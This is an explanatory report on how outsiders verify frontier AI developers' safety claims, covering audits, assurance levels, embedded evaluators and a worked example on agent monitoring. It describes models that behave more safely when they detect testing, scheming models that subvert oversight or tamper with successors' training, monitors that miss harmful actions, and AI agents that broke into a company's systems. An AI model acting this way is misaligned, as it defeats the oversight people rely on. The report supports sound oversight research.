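# Independent verification of frontier AI safety when the evidence is divided

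## Who holds which evidence about a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a current example. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the problems described here arise mainly with models whose weights stay private.

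Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of harm that a frontier model may involve. Someone may misuse the model, for example in a cyberattack. The model may do something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Someone may steal the model or related data. Interacting with the model may also harm people, for instance if they become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The developer holds most of the evidence about these harms, but governments, outside specialists who test models, businesses that buy access, and individual users also hold some. Anyone checking a developer's assurances therefore starts with only part of the evidence.

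### How a model is made and what each stage leaves behind

A language model is a large network of simple calculations, and its weights set the strength of each connection. In training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer then trains the model further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers or completed tasks, until it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses certain requests. Training leaves behind the training data, records of the computing power used, saved intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints), the final weights, and any notes staff made about problems.

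Outsiders see little of the evidence about how a frontier model was trained. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an annual index of how much developers disclose, checks, item by item, what OpenAI published about its o3 model. The first 29 items concern training data and computing resources. OpenAI earned a point on one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It did not disclose the size or language mix of the training data, or how much computing power the final training run used and how long it lasted.

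When a trained model runs, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, from its weights and the input. The weights and activations together are called the model internals. Many frontier models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from customers. Evaluators can read a chain of thought much more easily than they can interpret activations, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

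Before release, the developer's staff measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding security holes. They also attack its safeguards to see whether they hold, which is called red-teaming. These evaluations produce scores and transcripts, along with internal messages and meeting records in which people argued over whether the results were good enough. The developer publishes a small part of this evidence in a system card, the document it issues alongside a new model.

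Deployment often begins with internal deployment, when the developer's staff use a new model for their own work, sometimes well before anyone outside the company can. The developer then releases the model to customers through its own apps, a programming interface (API) that other software can call, or a cloud provider. Each use can add to the deployment log, the stored record of what people asked the model, what it answered and what it did. If something goes wrong, there may also be a harm report, which could be a complaint, a police report, or the traces of a break-in on a victim's computers.

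### What each party can see

The table gives the usual position for a model with private weights. Contracts and laws change individual cells, and later sections deal with how.

| | Developer | Governments | Outside evaluators | Enterprise customers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Full access | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Chain of thought | Full access | In some tests | In some tests, by agreement | Often hidden | Often hidden |
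| Training data and computing records | Full access | What the developer shares or the law requires | Little, and hard to check | What the developer publishes | What the developer publishes |
| Test results | Its own, and those that others send it | Their own, some of them secret | Their own | Trials in their own business | What others publish |
| Internal messages and decisions | Full access | On request or by legal power | Only by special agreement | No | No |
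| Deployment logs | Most, except where it has promised to keep none | On request or by legal power | Seldom | Their own | Their own conversations |
| Harm reports | Complaints that reach it | Police and regulators' files | Published cases | Their own incidents | Their own experience |
| Knowledge of attackers | Abuse seen on its own service | Secret intelligence | Their own research | Attacks on their own systems | Little |
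| Gains from disclosing | Trust, sales | Quicker repairs, public confidence | Reputation, influence | Repairs, a safer product | Redress, a warning to others |
| Risks in disclosing | Trade secrets, help to attackers, lawsuits | Exposed sources and methods | Lost access, spoiled tests | Clients' confidences | Privacy |

The developer holds more of the evidence than anyone else, and this imbalance is the root of the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers often do not know what data a developer used, what safety problems came up during development or how a model did on internal tests. Disclosure can help a developer sell its model, since a credible outside check can reassure a hospital or ministry that is hesitating to buy. But the disclosed documents could also save a competitor months of work.

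Governments see more of the evidence than the public does. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. What else a government learns may depend on the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the developer "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. The information "may include" characteristics of the model, the design of the tests and their results, but the paper notes that the company decides what to include.

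Governments also withhold evidence. A warning about a weakness in a model lets the developer fix it, but may also reveal how an intelligence service learned of it or show others how to exploit it. A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposes that the US centre publish one tier of its evaluations and keep a classified process alongside, which would give outsiders some government results to compare with the developers' own.

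An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its practices but is not owned by the developer. Most evaluators have only black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. White-box access, which also lets them read or alter model internals, is rare. Even evaluators with special arrangements complain about the terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes inconsistent access, information about the model that evaluators often cannot verify, and testing periods of days rather than weeks.

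Some evaluators get much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could go into the public report. An evaluator with this access can compare developers, which no developer can do from its own files.

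Evaluators also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of held-out test sets, questions that an evaluator keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. If a developer can read the questions during a test, the next result may be meaningless. Evaluators also have reason to be careful about what they publish, because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

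An enterprise customer, such as a bank that has built a model into its own software, knows what the model did in its business and whether its answers were right, while the developer may know neither. The customer cannot see the model's internals or whether other customers have had the same trouble. Sharing its logs might help get a fault fixed, but the logs can contain other people's confidential information. The customers Anthropic consulted for *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* must follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and many wanted only their own staff to read such material.

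Individual users have the record of their conversations with a model and know what happened afterwards. Someone who followed bad medical advice from a chatbot may be the only person able to connect the advice to its consequences. That person can seldom tell whether the case is rare or one of thousands, because companies disclose little about how their models are used after deployment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists such use among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, along with training data and computing power.

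### What the developer does not know

A frontier model's developer does not hold all the evidence about it, because the model can cause harm on machines the developer does not own. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent into the company's systems. The company had traces of the attack but did not know who the attacker was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the intrusion, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

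Governments may know of a threat and tell the developer little. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had found a report it believed was the basis of the order, and judged that other public models could do the same things.

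Part of the evidence had come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also offers its models through its cloud service. Amazon had called officials the night before to share a report on how it had got past the safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic restored access after about two weeks, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic's account comes from the party the order hurt, and officials may have known more than they passed on. If they did, Anthropic was defending its model against evidence it could not examine.

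Contracts can also limit the evidence a developer holds. Many businesses will buy access only with zero data retention, a promise that the developer keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI makes this promise to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and says that its staff cannot review the content. Safety software can still check each exchange as it happens, but if nothing is stored, it cannot connect the parts of an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces across many sessions or accounts. OpenAI was previewing a system meant to look across interactions without breaking the promise.

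Anthropic took the opposite course with Fable 5 and required logs to be kept for 30 days. The rule also applied on other companies' platforms. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers the model only to customers who agree to share data with Anthropic. Many regulated businesses found the rule difficult, and Anthropic has since designed an arrangement in which the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan the logs and send warnings to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on its strongest models, says eligible customers can have zero retention until the new arrangement is ready. An investigator who wants the full record of what such a model did will therefore have to ask the customer, and in the meantime Anthropic may have no stored record.

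### Testing a model, auditing a company and publishing information

Outside scrutiny can mean several activities, each suited to different questions. Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring what it does. A test can show that a model will write malicious code when asked in a certain way, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when a customer asks for such code.

That second matter needs an audit, which Brundage and colleagues define as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They propose that audits of frontier developers rely on deep, secure access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They divide an auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure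 for training compute. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification requires a safety claim, meaning a statement about a model or company that, unlike "We take safety seriously", is precise enough for evidence to show it false.

Auditors need both documents and people who can explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them gets no more done than an auditor with no documents.

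As models become more capable, evaluators have more reason to examine evidence beyond the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time, and a model with goals its developer did not intend could already have done damage, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. The risk also depends heavily on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. The argument about timing holds even though Apollo, an evaluator that has been preparing to work inside companies, has an interest in the conclusion.

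Evaluation awareness also weakens tests of the model. Apollo Research (2026) defines it as a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely under test. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found some evidence of a related effect when it gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so a tester who relies on the chain of thought to detect this recognition will miss it.

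Publishing information, or transparency, is different again, because it leaves the checking to whoever reads what the company puts out.

### Why publication and self-assessment are not enough

Developers have some good reasons not to publish all their evidence. Details of training are trade secrets. Information about how safeguards work, or about how someone might use a model to make a weapon, can help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both reasons for showing evaluators material that the company will not show the public. Logs and training data also contain information about real people. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed their privacy among the main risks of opening AI systems to outsiders, along with the loss of trade secrets and the legal exposure of researchers who break terms of service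 to get data.

These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but a company can also use them to withhold evidence that is merely embarrassing. An outsider cannot tell the difference without seeing the evidence.

Even if developers published generously, most readers could not judge the results. A score on a test of biological knowledge means little to someone who does not know how hard the questions were, how much effort the testers put in, or whether the model had seen the answers in training. Brundage and colleagues observe that published results rarely describe the exact test conditions or reveal whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Evaluators can partly address this with a conditions disclosure, a public statement of what access they asked for, what the developer refused, and what the developer removed from the report.

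The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. This overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition changed its criteria and included companies that it had not rated before. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, found that how much the public learns depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

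The other obvious remedy is to rely on the developer's own assessment. Its staff know the model best and can examine everything in the first column of the table, and no outside check could replace their work. But the company loses money and market position if it decides that a model is not safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where heavy reliance on the manufacturer's self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. Bringing in outsiders does not remove the problem if they depend on the company, as Enron's nominally independent auditor did.

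Developers sometimes report against their own interest. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but objects that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. He slightly overstates the point about discovery, since Hugging Face had caught its intruder before OpenAI came forward. He seems right about reproduction and verification, because a victim's server records can prove a break-in but do not show what instructions the model had, what it wrote in its chain of thought or how often it had behaved that way before.

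Auditors in other industries deal with the same conflict between secrecy and trust by reading the confidential material themselves and publishing their conclusions. The value of those conclusions depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports and how far it relies on the company's word. Auditors at the first level rely heavily on information from the company, while those at the fourth could rule out serious deception by it. The best practice at the end of 2025 reached the first level. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two not yet feasible.

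### How things stand in late 2026

Outside checks on frontier developers are still largely voluntary, although some jurisdictions have begun to impose legal duties. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed an accord at the White House in which their companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the resulting standards as voluntary.

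The companies have carried out the pledge in different ways. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its systems. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and plans to keep the right to remove certain information from the evaluators' reports before publication. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. When Krywko investigated that month, there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so two companies can both say that independent experts have examined them and mean quite different things.

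## Turning a safety assurance into claims that can be checked

No evidence could refute the assurance "our safeguards are adequate", because it leaves open which model and which harm it covers, how much harm would be too much, and when it held. To check it, an evaluator has to break it into specific safety claims, then work out what evidence would show each one false and who holds that evidence. The claims below are invented examples of ones a developer could make.

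| Safety claim | Evidence that would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses at least 99% of the requests for malicious code in a named test set | A fresh run with more than 1% of requests answered | Anyone with black-box access and the test set |
| No customer has safeguards switched off without a signed approval | One such customer with no approval on file | The developer |
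| Staff open every urgent alert about customer misuse within an hour | Alerts that staff opened late or never | The developer, and sometimes the victim who reported the misuse |
| The model has never shown one client of a bank another client's data | One conversation in which it did | The bank, and the client who saw the data |
| Nobody outside an approved group has copied the weights | An unexplained download, or a copy on someone else's computers | The developer, or an intelligence service |

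A single counterexample refutes the claim about signed approvals, but an auditor can never be quite sure they have found every customer. The claim about refusals is a rate, so its value depends on which requests, and how many, the developer put in the test set. OpenAI asks for something similar in evaluation reports, and considers reports most useful when they specify what claim the test setup was designed for.

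Even a precise claim rests on assumptions. The 99% figure is reassuring only if the test requests resemble those a real attacker would send, the developer has thought of the main ways to misuse the model, and the testers tried hard enough to get past the refusals. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions. They thought that many assumptions could not yet be well justified, and that developers should have to halt development where the justification was inadequate. An evaluator can treat each assumption as another claim to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists one such assumption, "Threat modeling is sufficient", as the seventh of the eight numbered claims in its case about misaligned models.

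### A worked example

This example is constructed, and its figures do not describe any real company. A developer uses AI agents for its own research and has software that monitors them. It assures the public that harmful actions by internal agents are stopped in time. For that to happen, the monitoring has to cover the place where the agent is working, the monitor has to recognise the action as harmful, and a person or an automatic control has to step in before the damage is done. Suppose that monitoring covers 95% of agent activity, that it detects 80% of the harmful actions it covers, and that 90% of detections lead to timely action. The share of harmful actions stopped is then

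0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684, or 68.4%.

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 50 happen where nobody is monitoring, the monitor misses 190, and staff respond too late to 76. These 316 actions succeed, and the developer stops the other 684.

| Figure | How to check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage | Compare the monitoring records with a full list of internal agents and the computing power they used | The developer, or an evaluator who can see both sets of records |
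| 80% detection | Plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags | The developer, or an evaluator with permission to run agents inside the monitored system |
| 90% timely action | Compare the time of each alert with the time someone stopped the agent and the time the damage occurred | The developer, an evaluator who can read incident records and question staff, or a victim whose own logs show when the damage began |

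If the developer truthfully announces only that its monitor detects 80% of the harmful actions it covers, most readers will wrongly conclude that about 20% of harmful actions succeed. The actual figure is 31.6%. The announcement also draws attention to the wrong remedy, a better detection rate. Even if the monitor detected every harmful action it covers, the developer would stop only 85.5% of all harmful actions unless something else changed too.

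The calculation also assumes that agents misbehave equally often everywhere, so that monitoring 95% of activity covers 95% of harmful actions. An evaluator should question this assumption. Agents may misbehave more where nobody is monitoring, perhaps because the unmonitored tools are new and badly configured, or because an agent is avoiding detection. If only 70% of harmful actions fall within the monitored activity, the developer stops 50.4% of them, even though all three of its published figures remain correct.

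The detection figure is uncertain too, because testers can plant only a limited number of harmful actions. If they planted 50 and the monitor caught 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which puts the overall result between about 57% and 76%. An average also counts every harmful action equally, although a deleted test file matters much less than stolen weights. Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use, which is sensible because a late response can still help with a reversible threat.

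### Apollo Research's claims about subversion

The worked example starts from a claim the developer chose to make, whereas Apollo Research proposes that evaluators start from the claims a developer *ought* to be able to make. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) sets out a design for these evaluations based on verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. It deals with scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

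The claims themselves appear in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day later. It narrows the subject to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. To continue safely, a developer must be able to claim with confidence that:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it;
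- the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
- the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An evaluator would check each of these claims against different records. They would look for rewarded subversion in the training tasks and the scores the model received, and for attempted subversion in the logs of internal use. The claim about internal deployment depends on the claim about detection, because clean logs are good evidence that a model never attempted subversion only if the developer would have noticed an attempt. Evaluation awareness weakens the tests, and the logs help make up for that.

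*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) splits the claim about detection into six claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue one, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The worked example left out the claim about trust. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a fault in the agent may also be present in the monitor, and an evaluator who tests the monitor only with planted actions could miss it. The paper does not cover containment, such as blocking an action or confining an agent to a sealed environment, so a developer could satisfy all six claims and still respond too late.

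Apollo Research is trying the design at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months on four questions that match the four claims. Because the evaluators have settled in advance what they are looking for, it is harder for anyone to redefine success afterwards.

### Confirming a result or testing it another way

An evaluator can check a claim by reviewing the developer's own work or running a new test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first approach confirmation and the second robustness assessment. It also describes outside specialists who extend the developer's testing, for instance when the company lacks expertise in biology, but checking claims is not their main role.

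Evaluators can confirm a developer's results by rerunning its tests, usually only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can uncover programming errors, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, or a score that depends on one setting. Evaluators can also review the method without running anything. For example, they can ask whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Such a review will not catch programming errors. In a third kind of confirmation, the holistic review, evaluators follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to deploy and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

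In a robustness assessment, the evaluators choose their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In the worked example, an evaluator who reruns the developer's planted actions may get the same 80% detection rate, which confirms that the developer calculated it correctly. But if the developer planted only clumsy actions, every rerun will repeat that mistake. An evaluator who designs subtler actions may find that the monitor catches 50% of them. The developer's figure would still be accurate for its own test, but the public would learn that the test was too easy.

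The Forum says that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one may need both. Its members have an interest in keeping outside checks proportionate, but the advice is reasonable as long as someone other than the developer has checked how far the model is from the threshold.

### How far an auditor trusts the company

An auditor may confirm a result but still take the company's word for the material it came from. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an auditor relies on the company in this way.

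| Level | What auditors examine | How far they trust the company | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | They rely heavily on information it provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | They rely less on its statements | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
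| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | They take few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range | They can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

In the worked example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor but accept the developer's list of internal agents, so the 95% would remain the developer's figure. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with other company records and interview the people who run the agents. An auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out a group of agents that the company had deliberately omitted from all those records. If a public report gives the 68.4% without the level, readers can't tell how much of the figure depends on trusting the developer.

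Claims also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a coverage figure from March should lapse if the developer gives its agents a new tool in April that the monitor cannot observe.

### What different access allowed METR to say

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues its case about how much danger its models pose. The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a deployed model, acting on its own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

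METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed this argument claim by claim. Anthropic had described nine routes by which Claude Opus 4 might help cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and made three general claims about why it probably would not. METR graded the reasoning behind each claim and the information Anthropic had provided, and stated whether it agreed. It agreed that all nine routes added little risk, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

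Some of METR's objections were about wording. Anthropic had not made clear how complex a "complex" task was, and METR suggested specifying the length of task that the model could not complete while covering its tracks. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify any evidence that, if wrong, would change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

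For this review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from tests of the model's alignment. It also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic answer a checklist of assumptions on which METR's verdict was likely to depend. METR could therefore tell the public that Anthropic had removed only small passages from the published report, and for sound reasons. It could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers had to trust both METR's judgement and what Anthropic had told it.

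In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. The argument relied in part on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed, and an evaluator who had only the report could have concluded only that the claim had not been shown. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests of the model.

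The reviews of the August 2026 report are the clearest comparison. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change during the company's check before publication. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but they cannot tell what the company left out.

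The November review covered the section on automated research, and METR had much more information for it, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company sets such a threshold to give notice before the risk becomes high. But they are separate claims, and a reader told only that METR agreed about the risk would miss the disagreement over whether the models had already crossed the threshold.

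| Review | What the reviewers saw | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal records, interviews | Risk is low, two general claims are overconfident, and the redactions are reasonable |
| May 2026 | Report and some non-public material | Risk is very low, but the report does not show it |
| October 2026 | Internal report only | Whether the argument in the document holds up |
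| November 2026 | Private report and extensive non-public data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed the warning threshold |

More than access changed between these reviews. The models became more capable, and the two reviews of the August report dealt with different dangers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Still, without seeing internal data, an outsider could hardly have questioned whether the models had crossed an internal threshold.

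### Verifying claims or producing evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies' claims about the risk that humanity loses control of AI, she writes, are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk. The measurements are also poor, because a model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

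She thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, find inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Developers could then copy safety methods from one another, which they struggle to do now because they seldom share details privately with competitors. Scientists with no stake in a company could help set standards. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is almost impossible from a verdict alone. She accepts that trade secrets will limit what can be published, and her own team did not publish its prompts or code.

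Anthropic's wording gives her some support. The claims in its August report use terms such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low", and two honest experts could look at the same data and disagree about whether "somewhat unlikely" was right.

Those who favour claim-based audits can reply that evaluators need not wait for companies to make their assurances precise. Apollo Research wrote its four claims itself, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. Supporters can also argue that a claim nobody can support is a reason to slow down, if Apollo is right that a developer must be able to make the four claims to continue safely. On Cotra's approach, such a claim is mainly a reason to do more research, and a developer might keep building in the meantime.

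The worked example suggests that each side is right about different claims. An evaluator with the right records could check coverage and response times today, because these are facts about what a company did. The detection rate is harder to check, because nobody knows how a more capable agent would try to hide a harmful action, and finding out requires the kind of science Cotra describes. Checking claims can also show which evidence to produce next. For example, after finding the staff survey inadequate, METR recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options.

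Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence seems the hardest to rebut. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders could read the conclusion but not properly judge it.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results. It was published in September, after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. An evaluator could spend months inside a company with full access and still learn little about whether harmful actions are stopped in time, if nobody had decided beforehand which records would count against the claim. In the worked example, the evaluator would need the full list of internal agents, permission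 to plant harmful actions, and the times at which staff responded to alerts. Even unlimited conversations with the model would not provide this evidence.

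## Agreeing the terms on which outside evaluators work

An evaluator that knows which records would count against a safety claim still needs the developer's permission to see them. The two sides agree on this access in a contract before the work starts. Because these arrangements are voluntary, a developer can refuse any term, and an evaluator that insists may lose the work to a more accommodating one.

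In September 2026 two developers promised generous terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions for a credible evaluation:

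- The evaluators are independent. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings. They control what their reports say, and they disclose conflicts of interest.
- The developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- The evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
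- The developer cannot retaliate over an unflattering report, for instance by suing, and the evaluators' funding would survive one.
- The evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. The exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. Transluce and METR would benefit from these terms. The forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators' minimum working conditions. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, were early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. The standard makes conditions easier to compare, but using it to document them does not ensure that they are good.

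Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in November. The table gives the main terms as the parties describe them.

| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | Staff, time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
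| Anthropic and other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Less access than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
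| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and probably OpenAI's monitoring later | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | METR publishes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
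| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Goodfire's researchers, using its own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

### Scope

A developer can shape the result by choosing what the evaluators will examine. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will review "select" alignment tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. If OpenAI selects the tests, Transluce can't judge whether the others are as good. A company with 40 tests could show evaluators its best 10, and an accurate report on those would mislead readers about the other 30.

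METR's first assessment at OpenAI partly avoids this problem. It covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run so far. Because the contract identifies the run by its size, OpenAI cannot easily substitute one with cleaner results. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within that run, though it will learn little about the smaller runs. As a different safeguard, Apollo Research wrote the four claims it will check. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

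Goodfire's work is harder to count as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider should not treat it as evidence that somebody independent has examined OpenAI's claims.

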